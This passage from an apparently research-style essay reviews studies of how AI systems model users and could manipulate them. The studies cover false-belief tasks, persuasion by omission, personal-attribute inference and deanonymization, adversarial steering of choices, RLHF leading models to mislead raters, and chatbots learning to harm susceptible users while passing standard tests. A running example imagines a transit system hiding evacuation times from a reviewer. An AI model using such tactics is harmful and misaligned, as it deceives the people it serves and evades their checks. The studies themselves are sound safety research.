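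A formal language can include judgements without including anyone's values. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals*, build the concept of a "serious threat" from more basic ideas such as cause and scale. In their theory of goals, one thing is more important to an agent than another if it is higher in the agent's plan, because losing it would force more replanning. Every plan has the same top goal, which they call thriving. They decline to say what thriving consists of because cultures and individuals differ so much on this. For most people it includes staying alive, but it may not for a soldier or a suicide bomber. The structure alone would therefore not determine which side effects are important.

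### Words for states of mind

A transit specification might require that passengers notice the exit signs, believe the departure board and approve of the fares. Engineers can sometimes turn such terms into physical ones, just as they can turn a "tolerable" wait into 480 seconds. "Passengers notice the sign" could become a letter height, a brightness and a maximum distance, but "approve" has no obvious physical equivalent.

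The most thorough attempt to define such terms formally is Gordon and Hobbs's book *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*. According to USC Viterbi's *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (2017), it contains 1,400 axioms, organised into 29 theories of psychological subjects, such as memory, plans and emotions, and 16 background theories. Gordon had earlier reduced a collection of strategies to a vocabulary of about 1,000 items, two-thirds of which were psychological. This suggests that designers would find it hard to keep psychological terms out of a task language for strategy. A language for track geometry should need far fewer of them.

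One axiom from the theory of goals shows what kind of knowledge this is. If someone wants a result and believes that some action would cause it, then wanting the result will normally cause them to want the action. Someone who wants the light on, and believes that the switch controls it, will want to flip the switch. A simplified version is:

wants(*a*, *G*) and believes(*a*, *M* causes *G*) and etc. → wants(*a*, *M*)

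Here *a* is the agent, *G* the goal and *M* the means. Hobbs and Gordon point out that the belief does not have to be true. The axiom therefore also describes a general way to influence people, because getting someone to believe that a thing leads to something they already want can make them want that thing too. If the chief engineer wants to save money, a system could tell her that a single staircase would save money. That would be good advice if the claim were true and the staircase safe, but manipulation if the system had invented the saving.

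So formal vocabulary can sometimes help a system influence people. This axiom would help, and it describes people in general. But almost everyone past infancy knows it, and it leaves blanks for what the engineer wants and what she believes. Those are the difficult parts, and a system that has only the axiom can't fill them in.

The "etc." is another blank. Hobbs and Gordon add it because the rule has exceptions, since there may be several ways to reach a goal and people choose among them freely. It stands for all the unstated conditions under which the rule holds, many of which a persuader would need to know. The person being persuaded might want to save money and believe that one staircase would do it, yet still refuse because she once worked on a station fire. The axiom allows for this refusal but doesn't specify how likely it is.

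Hobbs and Gordon also try to capture how people think they think, which may not be how they actually think. Under one of their axioms, someone who believes they have a goal normally does have it. This is reasonable as common sense, but manipulators often exploit weaknesses that people don't recognise in themselves. A reviewer may sincerely but wrongly believe that she reads every appendix. A system that relied on the commonsense theory would tend to make the same mistake and miss the chance to hide the evacuation times in one.

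The axioms mostly restrict what a term can mean without defining it completely, but an inspector can read them. With a language model, researchers have to test by experiment whether it attributes beliefs to people, because having the word "believe" in its vocabulary does not show that it does.

### Words for character

Personality psychologists have long treated ordinary vocabulary as evidence about people. Their lexical hypothesis holds that words such as "talkative" and "rude" reflect the differences between people's characters. Researchers ask people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on hundreds of adjectives, then look for groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. This method produced the Big Five traits: agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness (sometimes called intellect).

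If the hypothesis is right, a system might learn how human personality is organised from text alone. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tested this with the language model DeBERTa and 435 adjectives from an older study, for which they had 899 sets of human ratings. They put each adjective into a sentence about how a person's friends describe their personality, and left two blanks beside it for other words. They recorded the 1,024 numbers the model used to represent the blanks. Two adjectives counted as similar if they led the model to make similar predictions about the missing words. They then looked for the main dimensions in the model's data and in the human ratings.

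The first three dimensions matched with scores of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. They correspond roughly to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Neuroticism and openness did not appear clearly. Cutler and Condon adopt a guideline that a score must reach 0.85 to count as even fairly similar, so only the first dimension qualifies. Still, the result changed little under most rewordings of the sentence, and the larger models they tried gave similar results.

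A model's training text seemed to matter. A model trained on tweets recovered the three dimensions moderately well, while one trained on electronic health records did poorly. This weakly suggests that a system trained only on technical text would learn less about character than one trained on all kinds of text. The evidence is weak because some models compressed to save computing power also did poorly, and the models differed in more than their training text.

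The third dimension looks the most useful to a manipulator. It runs from "exacting", "strict" and "decisive" to "lax", "gullible", "suggestible" and "naive". A system using this dimension, with separate evidence that a reviewer was lax, might infer that she was also suggestible. Rich's program used stereotypes in the same way to fill in missing information about a user. But the system can't determine from the adjectives alone whether this reviewer is lax or which suggestion would work on her.

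The guess might not even be sound. In the 1970s, D'Andrade and Shweder argued that personality ratings largely reflect the raters' ideas about which words belong together rather than the people they are rating. If they were right, "lax people are suggestible" might be a fact about English and tell you little about lax people. Cutler and Condon distinguish their conclusion from this one, but they think most of what the ratings have in common comes from the meanings of the words. The average strength of the correlation between two adjectives was 0.25 in the model and 0.09 in the human ratings. Cutler and Condon attribute the extra noise in the human ratings mainly to differences between individuals, that is, to personality. So the model gave them a clearer picture of how the words are related, but without the variation that a model of a particular person has to capture.

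### What the words leave out

GloVe associates flowers with pleasantness and contains a rough scale of danger, but it cannot plan anything, and neither can the police analyst's crime formula. So researchers can learn a great deal about people from a system that cannot use that information.

Even recovering this information depends on the researchers, since Grand and colleagues chose the words for the two ends of each scale. When they used only one end, such as "large" without "small", the median correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06. The embedding contained the information in both cases, but extracting it required the right choice of words. A more capable system might find a way to extract it without researchers if doing so served its objective. Experiments that only read out what a system contains cannot show whether it would.

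Now suppose the transit system has a perfect version of everything above, including all 1,400 axioms, and wants the chief engineer to approve a station with slow evacuation. It is considering a report that stresses the low cost and another that stresses the handsome ticket hall. To choose well, it has to estimate this difference:

chance that she approves after the cost report − chance that she approves after the ticket-hall report

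The system learns from the vocabulary that people have goals, that they may care about cost and beauty, and that their beliefs affect their choices. The vocabulary contains no information about how strongly either report would affect an average reviewer, how this reviewer differs from the average, or what she believes about the station this morning. She may already have seen the evacuation figures, in which case neither report will help.

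An embedding cannot show how people differ either. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe theirs as something like an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe individual variation. They also note that operators often switch off learning when a product goes into use, so old prejudices can stay in it for years. An embedding that has stopped learning also contains nothing about a reviewer's change of mind last week.

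A language model can learn which techniques for influencing people work, and how well, because its training text can include psychology papers, sales manuals and memoirs by confidence tricksters. This knowledge is general, and the model can have it before it meets anyone. But it comes from whole sentences and books, and a list of task terms does not contain it. GloVe learned its associations from hundreds of billions of words of text, whereas a formal task language might have a few hundred terms and a page of definitions. Studies of embeddings are therefore good evidence about what human writing reveals, but much weaker evidence about what a task vocabulary reveals to a system that has read nothing else.

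Such a system could still get the missing numbers from its reviewers. Suppose it submits 200 designs, half with a cost report and half with a ticket-hall report, assigned at random. If reviewers approve 70 of the first group and 50 of the second, the system can estimate that the choice of report changes the approval rate by 20 percentage points. It could calculate this from a column of ones and zeros, without the word "approve".

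## How language models form a picture of a particular user

The transit system has to estimate what the chief engineer believes about the station and what kind of reviewer she is before it can predict whether a cost report will persuade her. A language model has an advantage here because its training text describes a vast number of people acting on their beliefs. Researchers have tested how much this training helps a model infer what a new person believes and what kind of person they are.

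### What a character believes

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children can reason about other people's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) adapts the task to text. In one passage, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna then moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back to read more of it, and the passage ends with him going to get the book from the "____". A reader who keeps track of what Sean knows will fill in "box", even though the book is in the basket. In a matching passage, Sean watches Anna move the book, and the right answer is "basket". Both passages mention each place equally often, so counting words does not help.

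The researchers wrote 192 new passages, so that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not have seen them in training, and checked which of the two words it assigned the higher probability. GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The human figure excludes nearly half of the participants, most of whom had failed a simple check on where the object was. When everyone who named one of the two places is included, the human figure falls to 73.1%.

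GPT-3 also leaned more towards the old location when the last sentence said that Sean "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he goes to get it. In ordinary English, "he thinks" often implies that he is wrong. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in people, and its size fell within the range they measured in language models. So a model that learned "believes" from text has learned something about mistaken beliefs that the formal axioms for the word do not contain.

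The 2026 study tested 41 open-weight models on the same passages. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Models ten times larger scored about eight percentage points higher, but the amount of training text made no clear difference. Training on text can therefore make a model somewhat sensitive to beliefs, but it doesn't always do so, at least in small and medium-sized models.

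Success on such passages can also be shallow. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to account for the change in belief. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the test shows why a correct answer about Sean is weak evidence that a system could predict a real reviewer.

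### Using beliefs to influence someone

A manipulator has to cause a belief, which is harder than answering a question about one. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the false-belief task. They gave a model a goal, such as making Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could not talk to Liam and could only move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it had to control what he saw.

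GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It created false beliefs about as well as it answered questions about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at creating false beliefs than at answering questions about them, a difference that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the gap between knowing and doing. Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, because creating a false belief usually requires hiding something.

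The transit system could use the same skill to put the evacuation times where the chief engineer won't see them. It would need a record of what she has read and the general rule that people believe what they last saw. But Slater and colleagues gave the models complete control over passive characters, who never went to look for themselves as a suspicious engineer might.

In a real exchange, a persuader also has to find out what the other person knows and wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced a game that tests this, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used it in three experiments. The persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Nine facts describe what the proposals would do, and the target is missing four of them. The target prefers C at first and would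 prefer B with all nine facts. Only a particular pair of the missing facts leads to A. To win by facts alone, the persuader has to find out which facts the target lacks and what the target values. The persuader then misleads the target by omission, revealing the right pair of true facts and withholding the other two.

The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In half of the games they could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half they had to ask. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and changed its choice only when the facts justified it.

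| Target | o3, had to ask | o3, could see | People, had to ask | People, could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that weighs only facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People given values to act on | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 used an individual model very well when given one, but could not build one itself. Random guessing would have won up to about 10% of the games. Against people who were following assigned values, o3 won half of its games without being told anything about them. It hardly tried to learn about them, asking an average of 0.4 questions per game while revealing 4.4 facts. The same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

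So o3 could influence people without first working out what they knew. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded partly because the targets were helpful. People volunteered what they wanted to know, and they may have gone along with the persuader when doing so did not leave them worse off. Given the facts they had, they never made a worse choice than the program would have made. The second experiment is therefore better evidence of persuasion without a model of the individual than of manipulation without one.

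The 94% in the last row comes from only 18 games, and its difference from the 43% is no longer clear when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. o3's failure to ask useful questions is also weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Its success when it could see the target's values may be the more lasting result, because many products now store facts about their users and give them to the model at the start of each session.

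### From a few messages to an estimate

Nobody has to fill in such a file for a model to learn about someone. Suppose the transit system wants to know whether an anonymous reviewer trained as a fire engineer, because fire engineers read evacuation tables closely. It knows from general text that about one reviewer in five has this training, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each message she sends then changes the odds by a simple rule:

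new odds = old odds × (how often fire engineers write this ÷ how often other reviewers write it)

A reviewer's first message to the system says "means of egress" where most people would say "exits". If 60% of fire engineers use the phrase and 10% of other reviewers do, the odds that she is a fire engineer rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 6:4. Her second message asks about smoke, which half of fire engineers and a quarter of the others would do, so the odds double to 12:4. Her third gives the capacity of a staircase in people per metre per minute. If 40% of fire engineers use that unit and 5% of the others do, the odds rise eightfold to 96:4, a 96% probability that she is a fire engineer, though she never said so. This estimate would be somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the clues as independent and people who use one technical phrase tend to use others.

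All the percentages in this calculation describe reviewers in general, and only the three messages are specific to her. A system with only the task vocabulary could infer nothing about her training from those messages, because it would have no information about who tends to write what. The numbers are invented, and a language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but its training on text rewards it for predicting what different kinds of people will write next.

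Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text at a previously impossible scale. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor the models' safety training was an effective defence. Staab and colleagues also warned of chatbots that draw out personal information with harmless-looking questions. A more recent test, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), used conversations that were at least partly synthetic. Of 2,166 inferences about the people in them, 76.5% were right on the first guess and 94.3% within three guesses.

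The model was more accurate on demographic and economic facts (80.4%) than on facts about mental health (74.6%), although people disclosed demographic and economic facts less often. It did worst on how often someone gets social or emotional support, where its first guess was right 39.6% of the time. The attributes that are easiest to infer may not be the most useful to a manipulator, who would often gain more from knowing that someone is isolated than from knowing their age.

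### Recognising someone the model has read about

A single clue is sometimes enough for a model to form a picture of a user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that can show the model the user's e-mail address. They invented sessions for 280 users: well-known people in AI, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. When the session included the user's name and profession, Claude could recall specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users.

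The model then behaved slightly differently on tasks unrelated to who was asking. With well-known AI figures, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. The effect was larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

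The made-up employees shifted the model's confidence and grading in the same direction as their famous colleagues did, but less, so some of the effect comes from what the model associates with an employer and some from what it has read about the individual. None of this was obviously harmful, but the model mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of its written reasoning, so an inspector who read only that reasoning would nearly always have missed the effect.

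In the transit case, the system's training texts might include the chief engineer's published reviews. If so, her e-mail address would identify her and give the system a detailed model of her without any conversation. Withholding her name would protect her less than it once did. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks out identifying details in a pseudonymous person's writing, searches for candidates and reasons about which one fits. With full internet access, it identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, doing work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. A system without internet access could not run the search, so removing that access would protect reviewers better than hiding their names.

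### Reading the estimate inside a model

These experiments show what a model can say about a user when someone asks, or how its answers shift. They do not show whether it forms an estimate of the user in every conversation. To find that out, researchers look at its internal state. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, often several thousand. A probe is a small program that tries to predict something from this list, usually with a weighted sum:

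score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h*s are the model's numbers. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* using conversations in which they know, for example, the user's gender, and then test the probe on other conversations. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report such patterns for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open-weight chatbots, and interpret them as a model of the user.

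In 2024, Chen's group published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and status from the internal state of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. The group trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without access to the chatbot's internal state, and it reached 92% to 98%. The role-played users' wording revealed their attributes so clearly that a probe could succeed by detecting the wording alone. Garg concludes that the high accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The classifier's results do show that a simple program, given a few thousand labelled examples and no other information about people, can sort these invented users by class and age.

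A better test is to change the supposed estimate and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three small open-weight models, using real conversations and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from income to whether the user meant harm. They then compressed the model's internal state after the conversation from about 4,000 numbers to 128. A second copy of the model received the questions and these 128 numbers, but not the conversation. The researchers adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first, so the 128 numbers had to contain the information needed to answer the questions.

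Holmov and colleagues could then edit the numbers, for instance to make a low-income user look like a high-income one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits changed the model's answers in the intended direction 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. But on average they also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. In ordinary writing, the edits could change the hero of a story or the film the model recommended.

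The clearest effect was on refusals. The model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of them after the researchers shifted its estimate of the user from hostile towards well-meaning. Changing the user's apparent gender had hardly more effect than a random edit. The model therefore uses its estimate of the user, at least when it decides whether to help. Whether a model would also use it to exploit someone's weaknesses depends on its incentives, which this experiment did not vary.

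The 128 numbers were mostly alike for any two users. On average, the similarity between one user's numbers and the overall average was about 0.9 out of 1. Squaring that figure, which is the usual calculation, attributes about four-fifths of each user's numbers to a default user and one-fifth to the particular person. The default user was a middle-income European man with no political leanings and good intentions. He plays the same role as ANY-PERSON in Rich's program, except that the models learned this profile from text instead of having it written by hand.

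If this structure holds for larger models, a developer could in principle enforce a ban on models of individual users inside the system, by letting it keep its default user and overwriting the remaining fifth with the average before each answer. But this would cover only the attributes that somebody had thought to ask about, and finding them takes care. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on planted statements about the user scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements, but only about 0.4 on real conversations. An inspector who relied on planted clues could easily conclude, wrongly, that a system had no picture of its users.

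### Taking the stored knowledge away

Because general knowledge makes a few messages informative, developers might try to remove it from the training text. In the best-known experiment on this approach, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but were otherwise about as capable as unfiltered ones. They also resisted relearning it during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. But the models could still use the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt.

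The same weakness would matter more for knowledge about people, because some of it can be stated very briefly. Moore and colleagues point out that a reader can pass a false-belief task with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A user could supply that rule in one sentence, and a project file might well mention that the review panel rarely opens the appendices. Knowledge about people is also spread across many kinds of document. A filter can recognise a virology paper, but the hint in "she thinks" appears in novels, news reports and complaints about software. Most of this knowledge would remain if psychology textbooks were removed, and removing every text that contains it would leave very little ordinary language.

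A direct test would compare two models of the same size, one trained on all kinds of text and the other only on mathematics, code and technical manuals. Researchers could give both models the passages about Sean, ask them to infer facts about real users from the users' messages, and have them play the persuasion game. They would then repeat the tests with a short introduction to human psychology in the prompt. If the technical model failed at first but nearly matched the other model after the introduction, filtering would protect people only until someone gave the system such an explanation. If it still failed, that would be good evidence that a restricted system cannot easily turn a few facts about people into a picture of one person. Cutler and Condon's weak results with a model trained on health records suggest that the technical model would fail at first, but do not show what would happen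 after the introduction.

Without such a test, the evidence about how systems model particular people comes almost entirely from systems trained on vast amounts of human writing. Even the smallest of the 41 models in the false-belief study learned from general text. The results therefore apply in full to a language model given its tasks in a narrow technical vocabulary, but much less to a system like AlphaFold, which never learned what kinds of people there are.

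A system can, however, learn to estimate hidden facts without any language. Garg also trained small networks, the largest with under 800,000 parameters, only on numbers. Each example contained the results of several imaginary studies of the same effect, which differed partly by chance and partly because of real differences between the studies. The networks weren't given the size of the real differences, which varied from one example to the next. All but the smallest network learned to estimate it from the few results in each example, because this improved their predictions. In the largest network, a probe recovered about 84% of what anyone could have worked out from the data.

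A reviewer's strictness is a hidden quantity like the one in that task, although the task did not involve people. A transit system could learn to judge a reviewer's strictness from her first few marks, provided it had trained on marks from many reviewers of differing strictness and could tell which marks came from the same person.

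## Experiments with systems that learn to exploit human responses

A system that can estimate a reviewer's strictness from her marks will not necessarily use that estimate against her. Researchers have studied this further step with optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting an output or a system to raise a score. If the score depends on what people choose or approve, optimisation may find human weaknesses that nobody pointed out. The experiments differ mainly in how much information the system had about people, from little more than the names of everyday things to a description of each user.

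### Pictures altered to fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier fail completely. Researchers find these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's output, then shifting all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score for the wrong category. The result usually looks to a person like the original with a little noise.

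*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these changes affect people too. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of the same picture. For example, the researchers pushed one version of an omelette picture towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants then chose, with no time limit, the version that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

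The smallest change moved no colour value by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Participants still chose the classifiers' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that wasn't used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and averaged about six percentage points above chance. Participants could still recognise the omelette in the altered picture.

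The classifiers had no data on how people respond to altered pictures. But they learned from photographs that people took and category labels that people use, so their training data contained some information about people. They resemble a restricted system that has only a human task vocabulary. Veerabadran and colleagues think the effect arises because people and classifiers are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, the photographs may matter more than the labels. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with classifiers trained on categories that no human uses.

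An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people and classifiers agreed only weakly about such images. Agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as superficial colour cues and the choice of answers. This differs little from the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found, which is also close to chance. They could detect the effect because they had hundreds of participants and compared nearly identical pictures.

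A transit system trained on photographs labelled "spacious" and "cramped" might therefore make a drawing of a ticket hall look very slightly roomier. That would influence a reviewer covertly without any model of that person. The effect would be very weak, and probably wouldn't sway a reviewer with any real reason to prefer another design. Veerabadran and colleagues worry more about the effect across a population, because a computer can alter huge numbers of images automatically. They don't know whether the method works for qualities such as trustworthiness, which would be more useful to a manipulator than resemblance to a cat.

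### Steering choices with a general model

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did give their system data on behaviour. In their first game, a person repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and one on the right, and earns a cent whenever a smiling face appears. Before each choice, a program secretly decides which squares would pay, to make the person prefer one side, called the target. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the whole game, so neither side is better overall.

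The researchers fitted a small neural network to the recorded choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary, so that it predicted a player's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then froze that network and used it as a simulated player to train a second program, the adversary, which scored a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, those people chose the target 70% of the time.

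The adversary worked mainly by placing the non-target side's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that side. Players rarely saw those rewards, so they had good reason to believe that the target side gave more rewards. This influence was covert and needed only a very simple model of human behavior. The researchers considered networks of three to ten units, whereas a modern language model has billions of adjustable numbers. This raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky's proposal to permit only crude models of people, because a model can be crude in almost every respect and still capture the one habit that a manipulator needs.

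The 70% result came from knowledge of both people in general and the particular player. The network's fixed settings described how people in general respond to rewards. As each new player made choices, the network kept a running summary of them, which the adversary used to time the rewards. The summary was a small model of that player, built during the game and limited to it.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, then tested it on simulated people. It achieved 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. Both adversaries could react to every choice, so reacting to an individual was much less effective without an accurate general model for interpreting that person's choices.

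General knowledge also worked when the adversary received no information about the player, including their reactions. In another game, players had to press a key for a common symbol and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared. It had trained on a model of 770 earlier players, who made more mistakes on rare symbols as the game went on. It therefore put more of the rare symbols towards the end, but spread them out so that players would not become alert. New players made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came at random. This exploits a weakness that most people share, as does burying the evacuation times on page 400.

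A later competition used the choice game with 3,521 people. Some entries were fixed schedules of rewards, while others reacted to the player. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the two most successful entries, which were nearly identical and both reacted to the player. With these entries, players chose the target 69.8% of the time on average, compared with roughly 65% for the best fixed schedule. So the fixed schedule achieved about 15 of the 20 points above chance without any information about the player. This division is only rough, because the entries differed in other ways too.

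Shani-Narkiss and colleagues started from the idea that people like regular patterns and dislike seeing them break, without fitting a model to anyone's choices. Their program gave rewards on the target side in a regular sequence, which continued only as long as the player kept choosing that side. This did about as well as Dezfouli's trained adversary, though with different players. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes instead that designs based on quantitative models of choice are the most successful at shaping behaviour in such a task. With either approach, the designers knew something about people in general before the game began.

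A user could also tell a restricted system in one sentence that people are attracted to patterns. This attraction reduced the players' rewards. Among those facing the winning program, players who divided their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards, while the others found about 25.

Dezfouli and colleagues' last game shows that whether a system uses a model of people to exploit them can depend on its objective. A player receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can invest some of it with a partner. The experimenters triple the investment, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers fitted one model to the behaviour of 232 people and used it to train two partners. The partner trained to earn as much as possible built trust by returning a lot at first, then exploited it by returning sharply less, and nothing in the last round. The partner trained to equalise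 the two players' earnings did not exploit people's trust for its own gain, and it produced a smaller earnings gap than a partner that acted at random.

These games make steering unusually easy because the program controls everything the player sees, the stakes are a few cents, and the squares mean nothing to anyone. A chief engineer already has opinions about tunnels, can ask a colleague, and may lose her job if the station is unsafe. The games show that optimisation can find weaknesses shared by many people, but the size of the effect in a game is a poor guide to how strongly a program could steer her at work.

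### Training on the approval of raters

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this kind of training teaches models to sound authoritative when they are wrong.

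Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten.

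Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. People also became worse at spotting errors. On the passages, they accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before the training and 65% to 70% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. They spent about as much time checking as before, so carelessness does not explain the change.

In the programming experiment, information about reviewers entered training through the score. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they watched how their programmers checked code. The programmers usually ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Its score therefore depended on a weakness in how people check programs.

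When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward led the models to mislead people, since they started with the same general knowledge of language and people in both cases.

A rerun by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how typical the result is. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The program that scored the answers was not given the passages. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly and the program could not identify correct answers, the model could improve its score only by sounding plausible.

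Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, but its reward no longer rose as its accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut short about a third of the problems.

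*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitates reviewers who have no time to read it. Both points reasonably describe some real situations, but the original paper presented the result as a consequence of ordinary training, and the rerun makes that claim hard to maintain.

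The finding that real people accepted more wrong answers still holds, but the explanation now depends on the system having no better way to earn approval. A transit system could be in that position if it had no evacuation simulator and its reviewers had no time to run one. Training would then favour reports that make stations sound safe. If the system could work out how to make stations safer, and the reviewers could tell, the same training might mostly produce safer stations. General knowledge about reviewers is therefore most dangerous where nobody can easily check the work.

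The problem may also be hard to find afterwards. Earlier researchers had used a kind of probe to detect programs with deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried this kind of probe on the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

User ratings differ from paid reviewers' ratings because a chatbot usually has some information about the user before it answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would lead a chatbot to use that information against people. They had a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. They trained the model to produce more of the replies that users liked, then repeated the process with the updated model.

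In the most relevant test, users brought personal problems to a chatbot acting as a therapist, which was also given a short description of each user. A few users, sometimes only 2%, were overdependent or easily convinced, and rewarded replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to give harmful replies to the susceptible users but still advised everyone else properly. Cues in the descriptions were enough for it to do this without being told outright that these users were gullible.

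A simple calculation shows why being able to tell users apart matters so much. Say that a harmful reply raises approval by 40 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model treats everyone alike, the average change in approval is

0.02 × 40 − 0.98 × 10 = −9 points

and training will discourage the reply. If the model can recognise the 2% and give the harmful reply only to them, the average rises by 0.8 points. That is a tiny gain, but it is still a gain. With these invented numbers, a model that cannot tell users apart would benefit from the harmful reply only if more than a fifth of users were susceptible.

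This is good evidence for the view that models of particular people create a distinct danger. A model's ignorance about individuals protects unusual people, because a tactic that works only on them loses too much approval from other users, but it doesn't protect against a tactic that works on nearly everyone. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model judged by paid raters can learn only tactics that work on average, because it generally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. The exception is when raters converse with the model and reveal something about themselves.

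However, the model in this experiment needed only fairly general information about individual users. It had learned during training what susceptible users reward, and at run time it only had to identify which kind of user it was talking to.

Average scores on standard tests can hide the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in one the trained model switched from an obvious lie to subtler steering. The trained model's written reasoning often justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

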